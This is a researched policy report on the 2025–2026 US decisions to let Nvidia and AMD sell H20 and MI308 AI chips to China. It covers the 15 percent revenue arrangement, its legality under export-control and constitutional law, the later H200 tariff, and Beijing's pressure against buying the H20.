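Until July 2025, critics of Nvidia's business in China often wrote letters in pairs, one Republican and one Democrat. These pairs included Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi, Warren and Josh Hawley, and Warren and Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana. In June, Warren and Banks objected to Nvidia's reported plan for a research center in Shanghai, arguing that it would expose chip designs to theft and train engineers for Chinese competitors (Senator Jim Banks's office's *Banks, Warren Press NVIDIA on National Security Risks of Shanghai R&D Facility* (2025)). On July 11, the day after Huang met Trump, they asked Huang not to use his upcoming trip to China to meet companies suspected of undermining US export controls (Business Day, 2025).

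People with different reasons for distrusting Nvidia came together over the H20. Warren emphasized corporate lobbying and the interests of small American companies, while Banks and Moolenaar emphasized the threat from the Chinese Communist Party. Both concerns led them to conclude that a very profitable company should not decide what China could buy. People from conservative institutions, including Oren Cass of American Compass and Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, signed the July experts' letter alongside people who had served in Democratic administrations.

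Republicans were divided. Some Trump administration officials defended the sales, while BIS staff in the same administration were drafting tougher measures against Huawei and Chinese chip factories, according to Rhodium Group. Democrats had not been consistent either, since the H20 was sold without a license for the last year or so of the Biden administration. In their February letter, Warren and Hawley blamed "multiple administrations."

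After Trump approved the sales, however, the parties mostly wrote separately. Moolenaar sent his July letter alone. Nine days later, Krishnamoorthi and another Democrat, Gregory Meeks, wrote a letter objecting to the use of export controls as a bargaining chip (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025). Five Democratic senators, including Warren and the minority leader, Chuck Schumer, wrote to Lutnick on July 28 and complained that the administration had not consulted Congress (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Top Senate Democrats Sound Alarm on Administration’s Decision*, 2025).

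Republican critics also became milder. Hawley had called for H20 controls in February, but on July 29 he told Export Compliance Daily that the decision was "not my favorite thing". He said that if Washington wasn't going to control the chips, it would need controls on data centers in China. Opposing the sales now meant opposing a decision by their own president, so Republicans may have softened their criticism without changing their minds about the H20.

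### Objections to the sale and objections to the fee

The 15 percent arrangement in August added a new complaint, that the government should not make money from export licenses, whatever the product. Opponents of the sales thought China should not have the chip at any price. Many members of Congress held both views, but someone who considered the H20 harmless could still object to the fee.

Krishnamoorthi said that if the chips were dangerous, the government should prohibit the sales instead of profiting from them (Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions*). Trump avoided this objection by calling the H20 "obsolete" and saying that China already had an equivalent under another name. But if that was true, the government had little reason to require a license for it in the first place.

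Others worried about how the deal would affect future decisions. Moolenaar warned against a precedent that would give the government an incentive to approve sales of technology that improved China's AI. Peter Harrell, who served on Biden's National Security Council, similarly warned that government agencies might issue harmful licenses "because they want the cash". Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, expected other companies to seek similar deals. These objections do not depend on how powerful the H20 is and apply equally to jet engines or chipmaking machines.

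By the time six Democratic senators wrote to Trump on August 15, the debate had shifted since July to include the fee. The senators repeated that the chips could strengthen China's military, but they also described the fee as "a commission on a sale" to America's main competitor and questioned whether it was legal (Senator Mark Warner's office's *Top Senate Democrats Warn Trump AI Chip Deal with China Raises Legal* (2025)). They asked how the government would collect and spend the money.

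Exporters were concerned about the licensing process. Jeannette Chu of the National Foreign Trade Council, a business association, asked how the administration would make sure that officials still judged license applications "on the basis of facts and merit". She did not argue for keeping the H20 out of China.

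## How was the 15 percent arrangement meant to work, and was anything paid?

Nvidia and AMD were supposed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed sales of the H20 and MI308 to China. The government never published a contract or a regulation, and there is no public record of either company paying anything. Nvidia's licensed sales were so small that it would have owed about $9 million. AMD sells far fewer AI chips than Nvidia overall, but it would have owed about six times as much for the last quarter of 2025 alone.

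### How the terms emerged

Nvidia announced in July that the government had promised to approve H20 sales, but did not mention a payment. Trump seems to have asked for one on August 6, when he met Jensen Huang. The Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, dates the agreement to that day. The Commerce Department started issuing licenses two days later.

The *Financial Times* revealed the arrangement on August 10. Lowenkron and Sasso (2025) reported the same terms that day in *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue*, citing one anonymous source. They wrote that the companies had agreed to pay to secure their export licenses.

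Trump confirmed this on August 11 and described his bargaining with Huang. He said he wanted the company to pay the country something "because I'm giving you a release" from the restrictions. He first asked for 20 percent and said Huang talked him down to 15, according to Fortune's *We negotiated a little deal* (2025). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the idea was Trump's, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bessent Is Open to Discussing Use of Nvidia Chips With China* (2025).

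Trump spoke only of bargaining with Huang. An official confirmed to ABC News that AMD would also get permission to sell, Good Morning America reported. It is unclear how AMD came to accept the same rate or whether it had a chance to negotiate.

BIS appears to have had little part in the deal. One of its employees told Export Compliance Daily that the announcement caught BIS officials off guard and that some career employees, including lawyers, learned of it from the media. A BIS official also said that the licenses did not list the payment as a condition.

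This omission weakened the government's claim to the money. BIS can attach conditions to a license, and a company that ignores them breaks the export rules. If the licenses did not mention the 15 percent, Nvidia could presumably ship H20s and pay nothing without violating them. The government would still have informal leverage, because it could withhold later licenses or block sales of better chips. Huang wanted to sell a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip in China, and Trump said on August 11 that Huang would come back to discuss it.

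### What the government left open

The anonymous official who explained the terms to Export Compliance Daily said the payment was a share of total revenue, and both companies' filings also refer to revenue, though some early coverage described it as a share of profits. Nvidia's gross margin in the quarter that ended in July 2025 was 72.4 percent, so an average $100 of sales left it $72.40 after production costs. Fifteen percent of revenue would take $15 of that, or about 21 percent of the gross profit rather than 15 percent.

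The White House had not settled much else. On August 12, Press Secretary Karoline Leavitt said that the Commerce Department was still working out "the legality of it, the mechanics of it", according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). The government never publicly explained when the companies would have to pay, which agency would collect the money or how it would check their sales figures. (Whether it could lawfully charge them at all is the subject of the next section.)

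Bessent said the revenue would help pay down the national debt. Fortune (2025) reported that he also hinted taxpayers might receive some of the money if the program succeeded. No published document commits the government to either use.

The Tax Policy Center also asked what would stop a company from avoiding the payment by selling the chips to a middleman in another country, who could then resell them to China. The middleman would also need a US license to send H20s to China, so a company that used this route to avoid the payment would be smuggling, which carries much more serious risks than underpaying a fee. The Tax Policy Center's broader concern about enforcement is stronger, because chip smuggling was already a problem and the payment would have made it slightly more profitable.

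### What the companies told investors

Nvidia wrote in its *Form 10-Q* (2025), the quarterly report it filed in late August, that US officials "have expressed an expectation" that the government would receive 15 percent of licensed H20 revenue. The company did not describe this as an agreement, and it added that the government had not published a regulation "codifying such requirement". Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, used almost the same words on the earnings call.

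Nvidia also warned in the filing that "any request for a percentage of the revenue" might expose the company to litigation, raise its costs and help competitors that did not have to pay. The filing did not specify who might sue or on what grounds.

In an interview with Bloomberg on August 27, Kress said Nvidia did not have to pay until she saw "a true regulatory document". "If nothing shows up, I've got licenses," she said. Crouse (2025) reported in *Nvidia Awaits Rules on US Plan to Take 15% of China Sales* that the company and the government were still in talks.

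This is hard to reconcile with Trump's statement that he and Huang had made a deal. Huang may have agreed in person to a payment that Nvidia's lawyers did not want to make without a legal basis. The company never publicly denied an understanding. When the news broke, its spokesperson said only that Nvidia follows "rules the U.S. government sets", which committed the company to little because the government had not set a rule about the 15 percent.

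AMD sounded more willing. On December 4, its chief executive, Lisa Su, said the company had licenses for some MI308 sales and was prepared to pay the 15 percent if it shipped the chips, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AMD chief says company ready to pay 15 per cent tax* (2025).

The company was more cautious in its annual report two months later. AMD's *Form 10-K/A* (2026), a corrected version of that report, also describes the 15 percent as an "expectation" of US officials and notes that the government had not published a regulation establishing it. By then AMD had shipped MI308s to China. Su's remark shows that AMD was ready to pay in December, but not that the government ever billed it.

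### How much money was at stake

In late August, Kress told investors that Nvidia could sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter ending in October if "geopolitical issues" eased, and more if further orders came in. She left these sales out of the official forecast. At 15 percent, the government's share would have been $300 million to $750 million for that quarter.

The Tax Policy Center cites a Wall Street research firm's estimate that the arrangement would raise about $2 billion. At 15 percent, that implies about $13 billion in chip sales, which was plausible because, before the April restriction, Nvidia had expected about $15 billion of H20 revenue in the first half of its fiscal year. The $2 billion would have made little difference to the national debt, since it is about 0.05 percent of the $4.1 trillion gap that the Tax Policy Center says the 2025 budget law created.

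Actual sales were far lower, mainly because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended on October 26. *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, in Nvidia's February 2026 annual report, puts total H20 revenue under the August licenses at about $60 million, 15 percent of which is about $9 million.

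At IFP's assumed price of $12,000 per chip, $60 million would buy about 5,000 H20s, compared with the roughly 1.3 million that Chinese companies had ordered in early 2025. Nvidia's revenue for the fiscal year was $215.9 billion, or about $60 million every two and a half hours.

AMD had more success, reporting about $390 million of MI308 revenue from China in the last quarter of 2025. The government's share of that would be $58.5 million. On December 4, Su spoke as if shipments were still to come, so AMD may have delivered most of these chips in the last three weeks of the quarter. The sales allowed AMD to reverse about $360 million of the roughly $800 million charge it had taken after the April restriction. AMD expected another $100 million of MI308 sales to China in the first quarter of 2026, according to Sun (2026).

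| Sales | Revenue | 15 percent of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| H20s that Nvidia hoped to sell to China in one quarter | $2 billion to $5 billion | $300 million to $750 million |
| H20s that Nvidia sold under the August 2025 licenses, as reported in February 2026 | About $60 million | About $9 million |
| MI308s that AMD sold to China in the last quarter of 2025 | About $390 million | About $58.5 million |
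| MI308s that AMD expected to sell to China in the first quarter of 2026 | About $100 million | About $15 million |

The table leaves out the $650 million of H20s that Nvidia sold outside China in the quarter ending in July 2025, because the 15 percent applied only to licensed sales to China. With those sales included, the total would be more than ten times Nvidia's licensed sales.

Nvidia also sells products in China that the arrangement did not cover. *Nvidia still isn’t sure if it can sell chips to China* (Gordon, 2025) reports that Nvidia billed customers there $2.8 billion in the same quarter, when it sold them no H20s.

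Nvidia's H20 sales probably did not recover later. In August 2026, Nvidia still assumed no revenue from data-center computing chips in China in its forecast for the next quarter. This suggests the company did not expect sales there to be large or reliable, though it does not prove they were zero.

### Did either company pay?

Nvidia most likely paid nothing. Kress had said that the company did not have to pay without a regulation, and AMD's filing indicates that the government still had not published one by February 2026. Nvidia's annual report gives the $60 million figure without mentioning a payment to the government. That omission is only weak evidence, because a company with more than $200 billion in revenue would have no particular reason to list a $9 million expense separately.

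It is less clear whether AMD paid. Su had said that the company would, and it made sales on which the government could have expected $58.5 million. AMD's report describes the licenses, the shipments and the officials' expectation, but does not mention a payment being made. The company might have paid or set money aside without disclosing it, since that sum is less than 0.2 percent of its annual revenue of $34.6 billion. But it would be odd for AMD to tell investors about an expected payment and not say that it had already made one.

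### Why critics thought the payment would distort licensing

The government does not normally gain or lose money when BIS decides on a license application. With a payment based on revenue, it gives up money each time it refuses a license, and it earns more from an approval if the buyer orders more chips or pays a higher price. Because more powerful chips usually cost more, the government would earn the most from the exports that security officials have the most reason to stop.

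This reasoning is behind former Biden official Peter Harrell's warning that agencies might approve harmful exports for the cash. The strength of the incentive would depend on who receives the money. If it all went toward the national debt, as Bessent suggested, BIS would gain nothing for its own budget, and a licensing officer would have little personal reason to approve more sales. The pressure would come from political leaders who wanted the revenue. In the H20 case the president had set the price himself, so Harrell's objection applies better to the White House than to the agencies.

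Derek Scissors, a China expert at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, said that risking national security for tax revenue was "effectively the same as cutting the defense budget". His argument applies only if H20 sales increase the risk to national security, which the administration denied.

Critics also worried about favoritism. The Tax Policy Center pointed out that the government would take a share of the companies' sales but not their losses, and might make policy that favored its partners over their competitors. Companies with political influence could also try to get exemptions. Thea Kendler, who oversaw export licensing under Biden, said the deal suggested that the process might not be "equitable for all companies". Some former officials and industry lawyers wondered whether the government would offer similar terms for sales to foreign companies and institutions on the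 Entity List, which need special permission to receive American goods.

The payment could also have worked against the administration's aims. To keep the same revenue per chip after giving up 15 percent, Nvidia would have had to raise its price by nearly 18 percent, from $12,000 to about $14,100 at IFP's estimate. A higher price would have made Huawei's chips more attractive to the Chinese developers whom Lutnick hoped to keep on American technology. But Nvidia's margins were high enough to absorb the cost, so the effect on Chinese buyers might have been small.

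### Bessent's reply

Bessent defended the arrangement on August 13, saying the government was not giving up any security for the money. He placed the H20 "four, five, six levels down the chip stack" and said the United States would not sell China any advanced chips. In his view, the sales would help make Nvidia's chips the standard in China, and the payment gave American taxpayers a share of the proceeds, Export Compliance Daily reported.

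The order of events partly supports Bessent. The administration had promised in July to approve the sales, apparently before it asked for a payment, so the prospect of revenue probably did not cause the original reversal. But Trump said he wanted the payment in return for lifting the restrictions, which is the kind of exchange critics objected to. He also said on August 11 that he might let Nvidia sell China a reduced version of Blackwell, a chip he called "super duper advanced", so Bessent's assurance about advanced chips was less firm than it sounded.

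Bessent also weakened his argument by proposing to use the arrangement elsewhere. "Now that we have the model and the beta test, why not expand it?" he asked, adding that it could spread to other industries over time. Leavitt likewise called the deal "a creative idea and solution" that might extend to other companies. But Bessent had justified the payment on the ground that the H20 was too weak to matter, and that reasoning does not apply to other products. Officials would have to judge the security risk of each product separately, knowing that the government would earn money from any they approved.

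Analysts who spoke to Fortune (2025) in August saw the deal as a one-off. Less than four months later, Trump announced that the government would take 25 percent of H200 sales.

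## Was it legal to charge for export licenses?

If Nvidia and AMD had to agree to the 15 percent payment to get their licenses, the arrangement was probably illegal. Congress has banned fees in connection with export license applications, and the administration cited no law allowing the president to tax the sales. The Constitution's ban on export taxes is a weaker objection, because H20s could go from Taiwan to China without entering the United States. The government's best defense is that it never formally required anyone to pay. In January 2026, the administration switched to a 25 percent import tariff for the H200 and similar chips. The tariff has a clearer basis in law but is more open to challenge under the ban on export taxes. No court appears to have ruled on either charge.

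### The ban on license fees

Section 4815(c) of ECRA, the export control law, forbids charging a fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. The Congressional Research Service found no court decision interpreting this sentence, so both sides have to argue from its wording.

Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argues that a share of sales revenue is a fee, and that it is connected with the license applications because it applies to exactly the sales that the licenses authorize. Dong works for an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, and wants someone to sue. But Trump's account supports the argument, since he said he asked Nvidia for money because he was releasing it from the restrictions.

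A defender of the payment could read the sentence more narrowly. Submission, processing and consideration are steps in handling an application, so perhaps Congress only meant to stop BIS from charging for its paperwork. On that reading, a payment that comes due after a sale, and grows with the sale, is not for any of those steps. According to a BIS official, the H20 licenses did not list the payment as a condition, which also helps the government.

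The critics have the better argument on the wording. The narrow reading leads to the strange result that BIS could not charge an exporter $100 to process an application, but the government could demand millions of dollars to approve it. "In connection with" is also a broad phrase, and Congress could have written "for" if it was only concerned about processing costs.

Getting a court to enforce the ban is harder. Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, but ECRA exempts BIS's decisions from review under that law. Dong argues that judges can still step in when an agency "plainly acts in excess of its delegated powers" and breaks a specific, mandatory prohibition. The plaintiffs in two earlier cases against BIS could not identify such a prohibition, but section 4815(c) looks like one. However, the Supreme Court warned in a 2025 case about nuclear waste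 that such claims rarely succeed.

BIS might also ask judges to stay out because export licenses involve national security. Dong replies that a lawsuit would concern only the money, not the agency's technical judgment about the chips.

### When a charge on exports is a tax

Under the Export Clause of the Constitution, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Congress could repeal ECRA's fee ban, but it cannot authorize a tax that this clause forbids.

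The Supreme Court has applied the clause to more than taxes on the goods themselves. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court has struck down a tax on bills of lading (the shipping documents for a cargo) and, twice, taxes on marine insurance for exports. But exporters still have to pay general taxes. For example, the Court upheld a corporate income tax even for a company that earned most of its income from exports.

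The government may also charge exporters a user fee, which pays for a service they receive. The leading case on the difference between a fee and a tax is *United States v. United States Shoe* (1998). Congress had imposed a harbor maintenance charge of 0.125 percent of the value of cargo, and a shoe company sued to recover what it had paid on its exports. The government argued that the charge was a fee for keeping harbors usable. The Court unanimously disagreed, because what a ship needs from a harbor depends on factors like its size and how long it stays, and the value of its cargo is a poor guide to either.

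The Court contrasted this charge with one it had upheld in 1876, for stamps on packages of tobacco for export. The price of those stamps did not depend on the amount or value of the tobacco in a package.

In *Trafigura v. United States* (2022), a federal appeals court applied the same reasoning to a charge of less than 10 cents on each barrel of exported crude oil. The money went into a federal fund for dealing with oil spills. As Dong explains, the court asked whether the charge was based on the quantity or value of the exports, and how closely it was tied to government services. It concluded that the charge was a tax and that the oil trader Trafigura did not owe it.

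The 15 percent payment would do badly on both questions. At IFP's assumed price of $12,000 per H20, the government's share is:

0.15 × $12,000 = $1,800 per chip

1,000 chips × $1,800 = $1.8 million

100,000 chips × $1,800 = $180 million

BIS has to check the chip, the buyer and the intended use whatever the size of the order. An order a hundred times larger might take longer to review, but not a hundred times as long. The 15 percent rate is also 120 times the rate of the harbor charge that the Supreme Court rejected in 1998. If Nvidia had shipped H20s from a warehouse in California, a compulsory payment at that rate would almost certainly have been an unconstitutional export tax.

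### The chips came from Taiwan

TSMC makes the H20 in Taiwan, and a chip shipped from there to Shenzhen is not "exported from any State" in the ordinary sense. American law controls the shipment, but that does not settle whether the Constitution's ban on export taxes applies. ECRA lists "export" and "reexport" separately, and "reexport" covers shipments from one foreign country to another.

Dong concedes that some cases limit the clause to goods leaving American soil, though the Supreme Court has not directly decided the point. A challenger could argue that the Court has read the clause broadly to protect the whole process of exporting, but the goods in the bill of lading and insurance cases were leaving an American port. So the government would probably win on this point for any H20s that went straight from Taiwan to China. The licenses are not public, so it is unclear whether every shipment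 did.

The chips' origin does not help the government with the fee ban, which covers license applications wherever the goods are.

### Who may impose a tax

The Constitution gives Congress the power to "lay and collect Taxes, Duties, Imposts and Excises," so the president needs a law authorizing any charge meant to raise revenue. The administration did not cite such a law for the 15 percent payment.

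Agencies can charge fees under a general law on government services, but the Supreme Court read that law narrowly in *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974). The Federal Communications Commission had tried to recover its regulatory costs from cable companies. The Court held that the agency could charge a company only for the value of the service the company received. A broader reading would have raised the question of whether Congress had handed over its power to tax. Dong argues that the H20 payment falls outside this limit because Trump described it as money for the country, not as compensation for BIS's work.

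The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which Trump had used to impose tariffs on most of the world, was another possible basis for the charge. But in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The act lets the president "regulate" both imports and exports in the same phrase, so after this ruling it would be very hard to argue that it permits a charge on exports.

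The lack of a law authorizing the H20 payment is a more serious problem than the Export Clause, because it applies wherever the chips came from. A court could also hear this objection more easily than one based on the fee ban, because ECRA does not prevent constitutional claims against BIS.

### If the payment was voluntary

ECRA forbids fees that are "charged" and the Export Clause forbids taxes that are "laid", but a gift is neither. A federal law allows the Treasury to accept gifts of money to reduce the public debt, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would use the revenue for that purpose.

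Nvidia's conduct gives this defense some support, since the company said it would not pay without a regulation and used its licenses anyway. If a company can ignore a request and still use its license, the request is arguably not a charge.

Calling a payment voluntary would not by itself make it legal, however. Nobody has to apply for an export license, so every license fee is voluntary in that sense. If that made the fee a gift, section 4815(c) would prohibit nothing. The shoe company in the 1998 case could likewise have avoided the harbor charge by not exporting. The Supreme Court has said that how a tax works in practice matters more than what it is called. A judge would therefore want to know what would have happened to a company that refused to pay.

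Trump's description of the deal suggests that Nvidia would not have received its licenses if it had refused to pay. Three House Democrats, Sánchez, Doggett and Thompson (2025), told Trump in a letter that BIS experts should issue licenses on technical grounds, not through "a mafia-style shake-down". Nvidia's conduct suggests that it saw little immediate danger in waiting. But the government could have retaliated later by refusing licenses for better chips, and a court might count an implied threat as well as an explicit one.

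Nvidia wanted a regulation before it paid, but a regulation requiring 15 percent in return for a license would have been the clearest evidence that the government was charging a banned fee. The arrangement was easiest to defend while the government could not enforce it, which may be why the regulation never appeared.

Jensen Huang gave a fuller account of the bargaining over the H200 in an interview with members of Congress on December 1, 2026. He was under oath, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). Trump opened at 50 percent and Huang suggested 15. "And then when he decided 25 percent, I accepted that," Huang said, as quoted in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026). Huang thus had some influence over the amount, but Trump made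 the final decision. This is strong evidence that the 25 percent was a price for access to China, but only indirect evidence about the H20.

### Moving the charge to the border

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, also spoke to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in December 2026. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said afterward that Teter had initially objected to the H20 payment and that Trump then "designed a way to get around the Constitution" (Palmer, 2026, *Trump Hit With Explosive Claim After Secret Testimony*). According to Meeks, Teter thought a direct payment had no legal or constitutional basis (The Intellectualist, 2026, *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales*).

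Both reports depend on Meeks, an opponent of the deal. The House Foreign Affairs Committee Republican majority's summary, *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), does not mention the payment. But Meeks's account fits Nvidia's refusal in 2025 to pay without a regulation, and the design of the H200 charge looks like a response to the legal problems of the H20 charge.

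Trump's January 2026 tariff proclamation works together with BIS's rule on H200 licenses. The rule requires chips to be tested in the United States before they go to China, so the government collects the tariff when chips from Taiwan enter the country. Chips for most uses inside the United States are exempt from the tariff.

| Objection | 15 percent payment on the H20 | 25 percent tariff on the H200 and similar chips |
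|---|---|---|
| ECRA's ban on license fees | Trump asked for the money in return for allowing the sales | A separate trade law imposes the charge, and the BIS rule does not mention it |
| Export Clause | Based on the value of sales, but chips could go directly from Taiwan to China | Collected on import, but the chips then leave for China from American soil |
| Congress's power to tax | The administration cited no law | Section 232 allows duties on imports |

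The Congressional Research Service calls it debatable whether the tariff complies with ECRA. ECRA's ban on license fees arguably covers a charge under any law if the charge is connected with an export license. The tariff proclamation and the BIS licensing rule came out a day apart, covered the same chips and carried out a deal that Trump had already announced. Defenders can reply that the tariff doesn't match licensed exports exactly. It might apply to a few chips that stay in the United States, and it would not apply to a chip that Nvidia made in an American factory and exported to China.

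Dong considers the separation purely formal because the tariff is still the price of using the license. That seems to describe accurately how the deal works. Whether the argument would win in court depends on how far a court is willing to look past the deal's formal structure, and there is no precedent under section 4815(c) to guide it.

**Section 232** lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security, after a Commerce Department investigation. The Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that the president could do so by charging license fees on imports. In *Learning Resources*, the Court contrasted Section 232 with IEEPA and observed that Section 232 does authorize tariffs, but it was not considering whether a tariff like this one adjusts imports.

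The Congressional Research Service also found that question debatable. The Commerce Department's investigation concluded that the United States depended too heavily on foreign chips. A tariff meant to reduce that dependence would apply to chips that Americans use, but this one exempts nearly all of them and applies mainly to chips bound for China. Those chips are imported only because BIS requires them to be tested in the United States.

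The timing is also awkward for the administration. Trump announced the first version of the chip deal in August 2025, four months before the Commerce Department finished its report, which it had still not published in March 2026.

Defenders of the tariff can argue that it encourages companies to manufacture in the United States, since American-made chips would avoid it. Courts have also traditionally given presidents some latitude under Section 232. That may be changing, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has since said the administration plans a broad semiconductor tariff with exemptions for companies that commit to American manufacturing, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. The government could defend the charge more easily if the chips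 for China were only a small part of a general tariff.

**The Export Clause.** Because the government collects the money at import, it can say that it is taxing imports, which the Constitution allows. But by routing the chips through the United States, the government loses the best defense it had for the H20, because an H200 that leaves an American laboratory for China is an article exported from a state.

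A challenger would then have to show that the tariff is really a tax on exporting. The Supreme Court has said that a general tax is permissible if the government does not impose it on goods "in course of exportation" or because their owner intends to export them. The tariff on H200s arguably fails both conditions, since the chips enter the country only on their way to China and would probably be exempt if they stayed. Dong compares the tariff to the tax on marine insurance that the Court struck down in 1915 in *Thames & Mersey*. Exporters could not realistically ship goods without insurance, so a tax on the insurance was in substance a tax on exporting. Nvidia likewise cannot ship H200s to China without importing them first.

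The government could not easily defend the tariff as a user fee, because the tariff is a percentage of the chips' value and an independent laboratory does the testing. The Congressional Research Service noted that the administration does not seem to have tried this defense, and considered the outcome under the Export Clause uncertain. A court that looks mainly at the form of a tax might accept the import label, but the earlier cases give considerable weight to a tax's practical effect.

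### Why there has been no ruling

Federal courts do not rule in the abstract on whether a policy is legal. A plaintiff needs standing, which means showing an actual or imminent injury that the policy caused and that a court could remedy.

Nvidia and AMD would have the most obvious standing, because the government asked them to pay. But they have little reason to sue. The Congressional Research Service points out that the government could respond to a defeat by denying the licenses. A company that won in court but lost its license would give up the $85 of every $100 in sales that it could keep by paying 15 percent. Huang told Congress that the chance to compete in China was "a big gift", Cameron reports. He added that if the government wanted 25 percent of sales of the more advanced Blackwell chips, Nvidia would "of course comply". Nvidia also did not need to sue over the H20, because it could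 wait for a regulation.

Dong lists many other possible plaintiffs, including some who could claim that the licenses hurt them. Huawei faces more competition in China, American cloud companies may lose Chinese customers who can now buy their own chips, and AI companies such as OpenAI face rivals with more computing power. American chip buyers may also have to wait longer or pay more.

These plaintiffs would have to show that the government granted the licenses because of the payments. That would be difficult for the H20, since the government promised the licenses in July 2025 and Trump seems to have asked for money only in August. It would be easier for the H200, because Trump announced the permission and the 25 percent charge together. A judge might also strike down the payment but leave the licenses in place, which would not help Huawei or OpenAI.

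Others could claim that the charge itself hurts them, a harm that a court could fix by removing it. Chinese buyers might pay higher prices, but Dong thinks they would much rather get the chips than sue. States that tax Nvidia's profits could argue that the charge lowers their revenue by reducing those profits. For the H20, the loss would be tiny. Even if Nvidia had paid the full $9 million or so and California had taxed all of the company's profits at its 8.84 percent rate, the state would have lost only about $800,000, and it actually taxes only a share of those profits based on sales in the state.

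States do sue over tariffs when more is at stake. California, Arizona and 23 other states sued in 2026 over a round of tariffs on nearly all U.S. trading partners, according to Law360's *25 States Sue Trump Over 3rd Round Of Global Tariffs*. That suit did not concern the chip tariff.

The Delaware case against Nvidia would not necessarily have settled the matter either. Two shareholders sued on January 14, 2026, the day Trump imposed the tariff. They alleged possible conflicts of interest and unlawful agreements with the government, according to *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China* (Montgomery, 2026). They argued that ECRA prohibits the payments, but they asked the court only for company records. Delaware law lets shareholders inspect records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing, and they often do so before deciding whether to sue a company's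 directors. A judge can order a company to hand over records without deciding whether anyone broke the law. The case has produced no widely reported ruling.

An Intel investor went further in March 2026, suing Intel's chief executive and Lutnick for money over the company's sale of a 10 percent stake to the government. The investor alleged that Intel's leaders had breached their duties to shareholders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm’s Sale of 10% to US* (2026). Nvidia's shareholders could try something similar if the records supported it, but they would have to explain how paying 15 or 25 percent harmed the company when it otherwise could not have sold the chips to China.

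Without a suitable plaintiff, the question falls to Congress. In November 2025, Representatives Raja Krishnamoorthi and Sydney Kamlager-Dove introduced a bill to stop the administration from charging fees for export licenses (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats: *Krishnamoorthi, Kamlager-Dove Introduce Legislation to Stop Trump’s Illegal Pay-to-Play Scheme*, 2025). Another House bill, H.R. 6875, would bar licenses to export certain chips to China unless Congress approved each one. New legislation could clarify what ECRA and Section 232 allow, but the president could veto it.

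Congressional investigations may produce evidence sooner. In November 2026, the senior Democrats on the two tax-writing committees opened an inquiry into the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. Meeks, who will become chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has promised to continue that committee's investigation, as ABC News' *‘This is only the beginning’* (2026) reports. He wants documents and testimony from Nvidia's board and senior officials, which could show whether anyone told the company it would lose its H20 licenses if it did not pay.

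## Why did Beijing discourage companies from buying the H20?

Beijing probably discouraged purchases of the H20 mainly to create a bigger market for Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chipmakers. Regulators had begun steering companies away from the chip by September 2024, long before Howard Lutnick's remarks in July 2025 or the security accusations that followed. Those events and the trade talks help explain why the pressure grew so quickly that summer. The policy had drawbacks, because Chinese factories could not make enough chips to replace Nvidia's and the country's largest AI companies still wanted the H20.

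The Chinese government never published a ban on the H20. Regulators gave their most important instructions privately, as BIS had done in April, so accounts of them rely on anonymous sources.

### From early guidance to customs checks

*Nvidia shares fall and its Chinese rivals soar* (Meyer, 2024) cites a Bloomberg report that regulators had issued guidance steering AI companies away from the H20. In March 2025, China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, was advising companies such as Alibaba and Tencent not to buy the chip because it fell short of new energy-efficiency rules, according to a *Financial Times* report summarized by Quartz. The agency was not enforcing the rules strictly, and Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s anyway.

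The pressure increased after Washington agreed to let sales resume.

| Date in 2025 | Measure | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| July 31 | The internet regulator summons Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20 | Official statement |
| August 1 and 10 | Social media accounts linked to state media criticize Nvidia and the H20 | Published commentaries |
| By August 12 | Regulators ask companies to justify H20 purchases or avoid the chip | Press reports |
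| September 15 | The market regulator finds that Nvidia broke antitrust law | Official statement |
| Mid-September | The internet regulator tells companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D | Press reports |
| By October 10 | Customs officers check chip shipments at major ports | Press report |

Neither official statement told companies to stop buying the H20.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), summoned Nvidia on July 31 to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20 and submit related materials, Fortune (2025) reported. A backdoor is a hidden way to get into a device. Under Chinese law a summons is not a penalty, and any fine would probably have been at most 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. A formal cybersecurity review would have been much more serious.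 The CAC opened one into the American memory-chip maker Micron in March 2023 and ruled against the company less than two months later. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to stop using Micron's products, and many private companies became wary of them.

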